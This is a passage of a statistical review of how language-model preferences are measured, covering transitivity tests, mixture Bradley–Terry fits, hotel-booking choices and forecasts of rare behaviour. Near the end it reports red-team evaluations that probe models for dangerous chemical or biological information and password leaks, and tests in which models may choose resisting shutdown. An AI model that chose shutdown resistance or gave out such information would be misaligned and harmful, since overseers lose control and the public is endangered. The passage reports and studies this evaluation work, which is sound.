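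### A possible effect of the labels

The paper's introduction says the results hold after controlling for label bias, but the appendix reports tests only for wording and order. According to the published algorithm, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair and used them in all eight conditions. If the dentist joke was "C" and the parrot joke was "T", they kept those letters throughout the comparison.

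Suppose a model finds all the jokes equally funny but picks the letter that comes earlier in the alphabet 62% of the time. Each pair then leans 62 to 38 toward whichever joke happened to get the earlier letter. A quarter of all triples form cycles, and these cycles appear under every wording and in both orders. The model would fail the test of strong transitivity without having any preference among the jokes. Whether the seven models had label effects this large is unknown, but drawing new letters for every prompt would have prevented the problem.

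### Unequal noise can break strong transitivity

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which gives every option noise from the same distribution, but false for Thurstone models in which the options have different variances.

Suppose a model has a fairly firm idea of the populations of Phoenix and Dallas but only a vague idea of Denver's. In a Thurstone model, we could give Phoenix a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, Dallas a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and Denver a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 8.5. Dividing each difference in means by the square root of the summed variances gives

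P(Phoenix over Dallas) = Φ(1 / √1) = 0.84

P(Dallas over Denver) = Φ(0.5 / √9) = 0.57

P(Phoenix over Denver) = Φ(1.5 / √9) = 0.69

Strong transitivity requires the last rate to be at least 0.84. It is 0.15 lower, even though each city has one fixed score and the noise is independent.

*Utility Engineering* fitted this kind of Thurstone model, with a separate variance for each outcome. Chawla and colleagues present their test as evidence against that approach, but the violations they found could occur even if the model were exactly right.

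A weaker condition gives a fairer test. Yang and Brandenburger describe medium stochastic transitivity, which requires P(xz) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(xy) and P(yz). The three cities meet it, because 0.69 is above 0.57. In fact, every Thurstone model with normal noise meets it, whatever the variances. Let d(xy) be the standard deviation of the difference between the noise on x and the noise on y. Standard deviations can't grow faster than by addition, so d(xz) ≤ d(xy) + d(yz). If μ(x) ≥ μ(y) ≥ μ(z), then

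(μ(x) − μ(z)) / d(xz) ≥ (μ(x) − μ(y) + μ(y) − μ(z)) / (d(xy) + d(yz))

The right side lies between (μ(x) − μ(y)) / d(xy) and (μ(y) − μ(z)) / d(yz), so the left side is at least as large as the smaller of these two ratios. Applying Φ turns the ratios into choice rates and gives the medium condition.

Each failed condition therefore rules out a different set of models:

| Condition that fails | Models it rules out |
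|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry, and Thurstone with equal variances |
| Medium transitivity | Every Thurstone model with normal noise |
| Triangle inequality | Every mixture of rankings |

Chawla and colleagues report one example that would break the medium condition. In the Moral Machine task, GPT-OSS usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. They picked this triple to illustrate the violations. Their published results don't show how often such cycles occurred or whether noise would produce as many. They also don't test the triangle inequality.

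Mixtures of rankings can also break strong transitivity, as in the cycle where each joke beats the next 60% of the time. The test therefore rejects only identical noise, and both unequal noise and several rankings remain possible explanations.

### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

To describe several rankings, Chawla and colleagues extend Bradley–Terry with components. Each component k has its own score θᵢₖ for every option i. The model's choice rate is

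P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ, the weight of component k, is the probability of using that component for a given choice, and αₖ is the share of its choices made by coin toss. Chawla and colleagues include αₖ because language models sometimes decline to choose or state that they are choosing at random. They allow up to five components, with a prior that favours using few of them.

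The effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ), summarises the weights. Two equally weighted components count as 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as 1.4. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
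| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen 2.5 have more than one component on every task, although two of these twelve fits did not converge properly. The other four models have a single component on at least one task, but that task is not the same for all of them. For example, Gemma 4 has a single component for moral choices but about three for jokes, and Qwen 3.6 has the reverse.

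The four values above 4 need particular caution because the fit can't use more than five components. DeepSeek's value of 4.89 on the Moral Machine means that the fit gave all five nearly equal weight. Perhaps DeepSeek's choices reflect at least five rankings, or perhaps the formula is wrong and the extra components compensate for its errors. The 95% interval for this value is only 4.86 to 4.91, but it was calculated on the assumption that the formula and the limit of five are correct.

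Chawla and colleagues also tested how well the procedure recovers components from artificial data. With one true component, the estimated scores correlated with the true ones at 1.00 and had a typical error of 0.01. With five, the correlation was 0.95 and the typical error was 0.31, with the largest errors in the components with the least weight. They describe recovery as faithful up to four components, although the settings they list are one, two, three and five. Recovery got worse when many components had similar scores, or when coin tosses decided most choices. All the artificial data came from the mixture formula, so these tests show only that the procedure can find components when the formula is right, not that the formula describes a language model.

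### Does the mixture predict better?

The best evidence for several rankings comes from predictions on pairs left out of the fit. Chawla and colleagues randomly divided the pairs into five groups, held out each group in turn with all its answers, and fitted the statistical models to the rest. In most combinations of language model and task, the mixture predicted the held-out choice rates at least as well as both ordinary Bradley–Terry and Bradley–Terry with coin tosses. The largest gains were on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

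A label effect can't easily explain these gains, because if the letters for each pair are random, their effect on one pair gives no information about another. Something in the answers must carry over between pairs, and the mixture captures part of it. But both of the simpler models assume the same amount of noise for every option. Chawla and colleagues did not include a Thurstone model with separate variances, which might have predicted the held-out pairs just as well.

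The gains also don't correspond well to the number of components. On jokes and cities, fits with several components often improved prediction only a little. The paper attributes the small or absent gains on these tasks to fits with nearly a single component, but its table shows clearly more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Eight of the 28 fits had a single component, yet all eight combinations failed strong transitivity under every fixed wording and order. OLMo on half-lives had one of the largest excess deficits, 0.077. A single component with coin tosses always satisfies strong transitivity, so the fitted mixture doesn't explain these violations, though unequal noise or label effects could.

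### What the components might represent

DeepSeek's answers about cities show how hard it is to interpret a component. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but it ranks third in two of DeepSeek's components, with weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st in the component with the most weight. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items.

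A vague idea of Denver's size could produce the same picture. The choice rates from the Thurstone example above, in which each city has only one score, also fit a mixture of two equally weighted Bradley–Terry components:

| Choice | Component with Denver last | Component with Denver first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix over Dallas | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Dallas over Denver | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
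| Phoenix over Denver | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Three rates are easy to fit, so a researcher who saw only these might conclude that the model switches between two opposite beliefs about Denver. With 50 cities, the noise and several-rankings accounts would make different predictions for some pairs, but the researcher would still have to fit both to tell which is better.

The components are easier to interpret in the human answers to the Moral Machine, because those answers come from many people. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, favors people who obey the law and have high-status jobs. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the largest human component, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's two main components don't match either of these human components. One of them favors saving a pregnant woman but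 sacrificing a child in a stroller, which doesn't look like a coherent moral outlook.

A component might also reflect one wording of the prompt. The mixture fit uses only each pair's total wins across all wordings and both orders. If a model ranked jokes one way when the prompt cast it as a comedian and another way when it didn't, the fit could return those two rankings as components. Repeating the test of strong transitivity under fixed wordings doesn't rule this out, because the component fits still used the pooled answers. Fitting each wording separately would show whether the same components reappear. This check matters most for a model such as Qwen 2.5, which answers without first writing any reasoning in which it could settle on a ranking.

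### Different mixtures with the same choice rates

Even perfect data on every possible menu may not reveal which rankings a model uses. Suppose there are four jokes. The dentist joke is a good pun and the ghost joke is a weak one, while the parrot joke is good absurd humour and a lawyer joke is weak absurd humour. Now compare two mixtures, each of which uses two rankings half the time:

| Mixture | First ranking | Second ranking |
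|---|---|---|
| Consistent tastes | Dentist, parrot, ghost, lawyer | Parrot, dentist, lawyer, ghost |
| Crossed tastes | Dentist, parrot, lawyer, ghost | Parrot, dentist, ghost, lawyer |

In the first mixture, one ranking always favours puns over absurd jokes of the same quality, and the other always favours absurd jokes. In the second, one ranking favours puns among the good jokes and absurd jokes among the weak ones, and the other does the reverse.

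Both mixtures give the same choice rates from every menu. If the menu includes both good jokes, each wins half the time. If it includes only one good joke, that joke always wins. If it includes only the two weak jokes, each wins half the time. The choice rates don't show which preferences go together, so the researcher can't tell whether the model has two coherent senses of humour.

Adding menus can't solve this problem, because every possible menu of the four jokes is already included. By contrast, an example from Yang and Brandenburger has too few menus. Two rankings both put y first but disagree about x and z, and the researcher can't tell them apart because no menu offers x and z without y. Adding that menu solves the problem.

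Data from pairs leave even more undetermined. Fifty jokes form 1,225 pairs, each with one choice rate, but the jokes can be ranked in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, and a mixture can give any weight to each ranking. Chawla and colleagues make this manageable by assuming at most five Bradley–Terry components, with 254 adjustable parameters in total. Because the likelihood depends only on the pairwise win counts, two mixtures that predict the same rate for every pair have the same likelihood, even if their rankings are completely different.

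The Bradley–Terry formula can sometimes break such a tie. If the jokes in each ranking above have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 from top to bottom, consistent tastes predict that the dentist joke beats the ghost joke 98% of the time, and crossed tastes predict 94%. This difference comes entirely from the assumption that each component's errors follow the logistic curve. With complete rankings and no errors, both predictions are 100%. The fitted components therefore depend on the formula as well as the data.

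### Asking for two choices in one conversation

To find out which preferences go together, a researcher needs more than one choice from the same draw. Separate calls to the model can't provide this, because each call could draw a new ranking. The researcher could instead ask about the two good jokes and then about the two weak jokes in one conversation. The possible explanations predict different combinations of answers:

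| Explanation | Pun both times | Absurd both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent tastes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Crossed tastes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A new draw for each question | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A few dozen conversations would be enough to distinguish these patterns. However, the model's first answer is in its context when it gives the second. If picking one pun makes it more likely to pick another, the answers will look like consistent tastes even if it had no ranking before the conversation began. The overall choice rates wouldn't reveal this, since each joke could still be chosen half the time.

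As a partial remedy, the researcher can have the model write about what makes a joke funny, then copy this text into two new conversations and ask one question in each. Neither answer can influence the other, so any agreement beyond what the model shows without the text must come from the shared text. Such agreement would show that written reasoning can commit a model to one ranking, but not that the model commits to one when it answers an ordinary forced choice. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for independent evidence of the components in reasoning text or in activity inside the network.

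### What larger menus add

Menus of three or more options can separate some explanations that pairs can't. Suppose a model sees three jokes two at a time and chooses each joke in a pair half the time. If it is indifferent among all three, each should win a third of the time when they appear together. If it alternates between one ranking and its reverse, the joke ranked in the middle never wins.

Larger menus also allow new tests that can reject every mixture of rankings. If choices come from such a mixture, adding an option can never make an existing one be chosen more often, because a joke that ranks first among three also ranks first in any pair that includes it. Economists call this condition regularity. It fails in the attraction effect, in which people choose a nice pen over a sum of money more often when a plain pen is also available. Experiments that use only pairs can't detect such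 a failure.

Regularity is one of a larger set of conditions, the Block–Marschak inequalities. For three options, they include

P(x from {x, y}) − P(x from {x, y, z}) ≥ 0

1 − P(x from {x, y}) − P(x from {x, z}) + P(x from {x, y, z}) ≥ 0

In a mixture of rankings, the first expression is the probability of drawing the ranking z, x, y, and the second is the probability of drawing a ranking with x last, so neither can be negative. If a researcher has choice rates for every possible menu, a mixture of rankings can produce those rates if and only if they satisfy all such inequalities.

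*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) applies this test to GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The options were 18 Apple Watches that differed in features such as size, colour and price. The prompt told the model to act as the buyer and reply with only the number of its choice. The researchers used all pairs and triples and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size, 8,807 menus in total. They queried each model 2,000 times per menu, or about 17.6 million times per model, and shuffled the order of the watches each time.

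These menus are only a small share of the 262,143 possible ones. For the rest, Chang and colleagues treat the choice rates as unknowns and look for values that satisfy all the inequalities. If none do, they find the mixture of rankings whose choice rates are closest to the measured ones. They calculate this distance as the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all options and menus.

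| Model | Distance | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.39 | 11.94 to 14.84 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.22 | 5.45 to 8.99 | 0.000 |

The distances look large because they add up differences over thousands of menus. Dividing by the square root of 8,807 gives a typical distance per menu of 0.14 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.08 for DeepSeek. For a menu of two watches, these equal changes in the choice rate of about 10 and 5 percentage points. Sampling noise can't account for the total distances, because the estimated amount by which it could move all the measured rates together is only about 1.4 and 1.8, the half-widths of the 95% intervals. Chang and colleagues also conclude that DeepSeek's choices are closer to a mixture of rankings than GPT-6 Luna's, and they report that the difference is significant at the 10% level by a conservative method.

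This result counts against mixtures of rankings as well as the independent-noise model, because no set of rankings with fixed weights, however large, reproduces either model's choices. It doesn't refute the fits by Chawla and colleagues, who studied other models, other tasks and only pairs. But a mixture can predict better than one ranking and still be wrong, so better prediction from several components isn't enough to establish a mixture of rankings. The pairwise data can be tested directly for part of each task, since the new software can handle up to 35 options when all the menus are pairs.

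The models may still have a stable ranking of the watches despite this failure. Suppose a model has a single ranking but ignores it and picks at random in 10% of choices between two watches and in 60% of choices among three. Its least preferred watch then wins 5% of the time in pairs and 20% of the time in threes, which violates regularity. A position effect that grows with the length of the menu would have a similar result, even though the researchers shuffled the order. The menu may also change which ranking the model is likely to use. For example, a menu of watches with very different prices might lead it to give more weight to price. Chang and colleagues report one distance over all menu sizes. Separate distances for short and long menus would help show whether the inconsistency comes mainly from the longer ones.

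## What can be inferred about choices that were never tested?

Chang and colleagues tested only about 3% of the possible menus of watches, and Mazeika and colleagues compared only 7% of their pairs of outcomes. Researchers fill these gaps with assumptions about how choices relate to each other, and different assumptions can lead to very different conclusions about the untested choices.

Suppose a model picks the dentist joke over the parrot joke 90% of the time and the parrot joke over the ghost joke 80% of the time. The researcher never compared the dentist joke with the ghost joke. The table shows what each assumption implies about the rate for that pair, both in this case and if the two measured rates were 60%.

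| Assumption | Measured rates of 90% and 80% | Measured rates of 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Mixture of rankings | 70% to 100% | 20% to 100% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 50% to 100% | 50% to 100% |
| Thurstone, any variances | 80% to 100% | 60% to 100% |
| Thurstone, equal variances | 98% | 69% |
| Bradley–Terry | 97% | 69% |

If the model draws from a mixture of rankings, the triangle inequality implies that the dentist joke beats the ghost joke at a rate of at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The rate is exactly 0.7 if the model draws the ranking dentist–parrot–ghost in seven choices out of ten, ghost–dentist–parrot in two and parrot–ghost–dentist in one. The rate is 1 if the other three draws are instead dentist–ghost–parrot twice and parrot–dentist–ghost once. Both mixtures reproduce the two measured rates exactly.

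Bradley–Terry gives a single figure because it multiplies the odds, so 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 become 36 to 1, or 97%.

The predictions of Bradley–Terry and a mixture of rankings differ more for options further apart in a chain of comparisons. Suppose there are six jokes in a row and each beats the next 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts that the first beats the last 99.998% of the time. Under a mixture of rankings, the lower limit on how often the first joke beats a later one drops by ten percentage points with each step, so it might beat the last only half the time.

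### Narrow intervals for untested pairs

Fitting software can give a confidence interval for a pair that no one has tested. Suppose a language model chooses A over B in 60% of 1,000 samples, and B over C in 60% of another 1,000. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that it will choose A over C 69% of the time, with a 95% interval from 65% to 73%. With 100,000 samples per tested pair, the interval is less than one percentage point wide. A mixture of rankings would still allow any rate from about 20% to 100%, because none of the extra samples compared A with C.

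The narrow interval is valid if the Bradley–Terry formula is correct. It measures how precisely the data determine the scores under that formula, but doesn't include uncertainty about the formula itself. Bootstrapping doesn't capture that uncertainty either, because each new fit uses the same formula.

Held-out pairs give an interval that depends less on the formula. Suppose the researcher measures 100 random pairs that were not used in the fit, and 95 of the predictions are within 12 percentage points of the measured rate. An interval of about 12 points either way is then reasonable for another pair drawn from the same set. If one particular pair matters, the researcher can sample it directly 100 times, which would estimate its rate to within about ten points without any formula.

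### PriceBench

A researcher can also infer untested choices from descriptions of the options. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how 28 language models from eight providers choose hotel rooms. It used 179 real hotels in New York City, with one to five stars and prices from $45 to $1,650 a night, and tested 450 of the 15,931 possible pairs. Each pair appeared four times, with details such as the price, room type and review score redrawn each time. The study also included 300 sets of three hotels, each shown six times. The models received every task in two orders, at a temperature of 0, and answered with only a letter.

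For pairs, the fitted formula is

P(A) = σ(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + Σₖ γₖ(x_Aₖ − x_Bₖ))

Here p_A and p_B are the two prices and f is the effect of price. Each x is another feature, such as the star rating, and γ is its weight. The constant c is the advantage of being listed first. A room's score is the sum of the values of its features, so the formula also predicts choices between hotels that never appeared together. P describes how regularly the model's choices follow the features across many different offers. Because the temperature was 0, it does not estimate how often the model would pick a room in repeated runs of the same prompt.

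Five models mostly ignored the features. Llama 3.2 1B chose the option listed first 100% of the time, Mistral 7B 99.5%, Qwen3 0.6B 98.5%, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B 88.2% each. Kireyev calls these models position-locked and leaves them out of his preference estimates. A website could decide most of their bookings by choosing which listing to show first. All five are small models with public weights, but size doesn't fully explain the bias toward the first option, since Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B are smaller than three of the five and did respond to the features.

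With the temperature raised to 0.7, four of the five models still chose the first room at least 89% of the time. Qwen3 0.6B's rate fell to 52%, but the rooms' features explained very little of its choices. Kireyev concludes that none of the five has usable preferences. That may be too strong for the two 8B Llama models, whose price effects at that temperature were more than eight standard errors from zero. They seem to have a weak preference for cheaper rooms, masked by their tendency to choose the first one.

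The other 23 models differed widely. Ignoring the rooms' order, the fitted formula gives GPT-5.4 a 99% chance of choosing a room that costs half as much as an otherwise identical one, and Qwen3 30B-A3B only a 57% chance. Kireyev also divided the weight on review score by the weight on price to estimate how much a model would pay for one extra point on the ten-point review scale when rooms cost about $250. For the 20 models with well-measured weights, the estimates ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. On the same two-room tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

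These values are high compared with published estimates for people, which range from zero to about $61 per point. But those studies measured different things, and no people did Kireyev's tasks. The dollar amounts also depend on the prompt, more than the order of the models does. When Phi-4 Mini reasoned before choosing, its estimate fell from $1,020 to $147.

The choice of formula mattered too. In the version behind these figures, f depends on the logarithm of price, so the same percentage discount always has the same effect. The highest estimate is about 16 times the lowest (95% interval 11.7 to 23.7). When Kireyev instead assumed that each dollar has the same effect, the ratio was 31, well outside that interval. The two versions ranked the models almost identically, so the ranking is much better supported than the ratio.

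The $1,071 figure is also a rate for small changes, scaled up to a whole point. For a full point, the logarithmic formula predicts that Phi-4 Mini would accept a price of about $18,000 instead of $250. The most expensive room in the study cost $1,650, so no data support that prediction.

### From two options to five

Choices between two options do not determine how often each option would be chosen from a longer menu. Suppose one room beats each of four others 90% of the time. If the choices come from a mixture of rankings, it could win between 60% and 90% of the time when all five appear together. It wins 60% of the time if no two rivals ever beat it in the same ranking, and 90% if all four rivals beat it in the same rankings. The softmax formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer menus, predicts 69%.

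Kireyev tested whether scores fitted on pairs could predict five models' choices in 300 new tasks, each offering five rooms from the same pool of hotels. Each model gave 600 answers.

| Model | Predicted favourite chosen | One of the top two chosen | First-listed room chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 84% | 10% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 78% | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 47% | 68% | 56% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 44% | 70% | 6% |
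| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 66% | 61% |
| Random choice | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The scores clearly help predict choices from longer menus, even for the position-locked Llama 3.1 8B. But the predicted favourite was wrong about half the time, and Kireyev compares the predictions only with chance. It would be better to compare them with a formula fitted directly to the five-room choices, which would show how much of the error comes from the change of menu and how much from choices that these features can't predict.

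The strength of the preferences changed as well. For Gemma 2 9B, the effect of price was about 40% smaller with five rooms than with two. The odds of the model choosing a room over an otherwise identical one at twice the price would be about 52 to 1 by the two-room estimate and 11 to 1 by the five-room estimate. For Qwen3 4B, the effect of price was larger with five rooms.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

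Predicting a choice between two of Kireyev's hotels that he never paired is interpolation, because the new pair comes from the same set as the tested pairs. If the tested pairs are a random sample, their average prediction error is a good estimate of the error on the untested pairs. The same is true of new wordings from a prompt population that the study sampled.

Extrapolation means predicting choices outside the set that the researcher sampled from. Suppose two price formulas both predict that a model will choose a $250 room with a $50 discount over an identical room without one about 70% of the time. For the same discount on a $5,000 suite, the formula with a fixed effect per dollar predicts 69%, while the logarithmic one predicts 51%. The researcher can't tell from the hotel data which prediction is right. New topics, longer menus and new model versions raise the same problem.

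Khan and colleagues tested whether a model's cultural values on some issues predict its values on others. They divided 65 countries among five models and asked each model to answer a 24-question survey as if it came from each of its assigned countries. The survey gives each country a score on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitude to uncertainty. They grouped countries with similar scores on all six dimensions, then did the same with every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the groupings using an index on which 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

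The models' groupings agreed with the full grouping at close to the chance level when they used few dimensions, but the agreement index rose above 0.8 with more. Including attitude to uncertainty raised agreement, while including long-term orientation lowered it.

The low agreement is good evidence against judging a model's overall cultural alignment from one or two dimensions, but the high agreement is weaker evidence that extrapolation works once more dimensions are known. The full grouping includes the dimensions already used, so agreement would tend to rise even if the six were unrelated, and it must reach 1 when all six are included. A stricter test would predict each dimension only from the others. Survey data from real people showed a similar pattern, so the failure with few dimensions isn't unique to language models. Because each model answered for different countries, differences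 between models may also have affected the groups.

Predicting one model's choices from another's is also risky. In PriceBench, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for a review point, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano $500. Models from the same provider were no more alike in their preferences for hotel chains than models from different providers. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict how they traded price against quality.

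Forecasts across model sizes have predicted ability better than these results suggest they would predict preferences. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted how often the largest of the Pythia models would solve maths problems from the results of models trained with less compute. Forecasts based on training compute were reliable only when those models included one trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. All these models belonged to one family and the problems had correct answers, two advantages that a forecast of a new chatbot's preferences would lack.

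Developers can test a new version directly before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes conversations that users had with earlier models, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. Developers can publish these rates as predictions and compare them with the rates observed after release. This method avoids extrapolating from one model to another, but it assumes that users will ask the new model similar things, which may not be true.

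### Responses too rare to appear

Some untested choices concern responses that a study could have produced but didn't. Suppose a model never gives a particular answer in 100 independent samples. The 95% upper bound on its probability is the value of p for which

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

If a response never appears in 100 independent samples of a prompt, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 0.03, or roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in a test of that size only about 1% of the time, but an application that sent the prompt a million times would produce it about 100 times. A researcher would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

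The bound, like an interval for an observed rate, applies only to the prompts that the samples represent, and it can be badly wrong when the same prompts are sampled repeatedly. Suppose 20% of prompts always trigger the response and the rest never do. A researcher who draws ten prompts and samples each one ten times has an 11% chance of drawing no triggering prompts. Treating those 100 answers as independent would then give an upper bound of 3%, when the true average is 20%.

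Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event without having to sample until it occurs. They generate random prompts and measure how extreme each reply is, for example by its length. They keep the prompts with the most extreme replies, create variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the next of four thresholds, the probability that a random prompt passes all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The procedure can work with as few as 200 evaluations, but it needs a graded measure. The letter chosen in a forced choice isn't graded, but its token probability could be used instead.

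The estimates varied substantially with the source of the random prompts, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models under controlled conditions and warn against treating them as the rates users would encounter.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability, which is how often a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that have never produced it can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion. The highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts may therefore indicate the highest in a larger set.

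The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). It assumes that, among the highest scores, the share S of prompts above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line puts one prompt in 100 above an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and one in 1,000 above 1%. Each tenfold step then multiplies −ln p by two thirds:

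| Share of prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and the line fits one of these, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the way language models improve during training, so the theory alone doesn't guarantee a straight line. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same population.

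The main experiment used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prompts tried to get Claude models to reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

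In another experiment, Jones and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. They varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant for a particular job, and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Forecasts are most useful when that probability stays below 0.5 throughout the test set. In those cases, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

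All these forecasts extrapolate only to larger sets of prompts, at most a thousand times the size of the test sets. The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same generator, and Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the type of prompt.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, used 30% of these prompts to forecast the worst-case risk among the rest, and reports that the forecasts were reliable. However, the forecasts covered a set only a little over twice as large as the one they were based on. If the split was random, both sets also contained paraphrases of almost all the same questions.

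*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the straight-line method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

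A rare type of prompt can cause this kind of error. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a particularly risky type, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 100,000 will almost certainly contain some. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can fix this if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones.

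Another test changed the type of prompt, using a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. When the test set contained only the mildest type of attempt and the later set contained the others, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

Their solution is to retrain the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model's other replies. But the training needs a large set of prompts that includes the risky types, so it doesn't protect against types no one has collected.

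## Do preferences measured one way predict choices made another way?

Most of the evidence so far comes from one elicitation format, the forced choice. A careful study in that format can show that a preference is repeatable, but not that the same preference would appear in a rating or a price, or that it affects what the model does when nobody asks about preferences.

Suppose a model picks a joke about a dentist over one about a parrot in 80% of 1,000 forced choices, spread over fifty wordings and both orders. This preference is repeatable, but the same model might give both jokes seven out of ten when it rates them separately, and might use neither when a user asks for a funny wedding speech. More forced choices would make the 80% more precise, but we still wouldn't know how the model rates the jokes or whether it would use them in a speech.

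*GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, compared twenty models using forced choices between two defensible courses of action. The models' ranking stayed much the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This is good evidence that the ranking is reliable for forced choices, but the benchmark didn't test whether it holds in other formats.

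We can put the problem in a formula. Treat the score that a model gives an option as the sum of a part that all formats share, a part specific to the format, and random noise between runs. If these parts have variances S, F and N, and the researcher averages over k formats with m runs of each, the shared part accounts for this proportion of the variance in the averages:

G = S / (S + F/k + N/(km))

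G is the generalisability coefficient. Extra runs shrink only the last term, so with one format, G can't exceed S/(S + F), however many runs the researcher adds.

### Five formats for the same outcomes

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated these variances by keeping the models and outcomes fixed and changing the format. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to the welfare of an AI system, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing its memory between conversations. He used five formats:

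| Format | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described outcomes | Thurstone utility |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points while a cost rises on a numbered scale | Level at which it stops |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the cost described in words | Level at which it stops |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate |
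| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it would pick | Thurstone utility |

He ran each format five times at a temperature of 1. Three models gave too many unusable answers to be included in the main analysis. One was Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of the questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero on every item that could be scored. The results therefore cover GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and may not hold for models that resist such questions.

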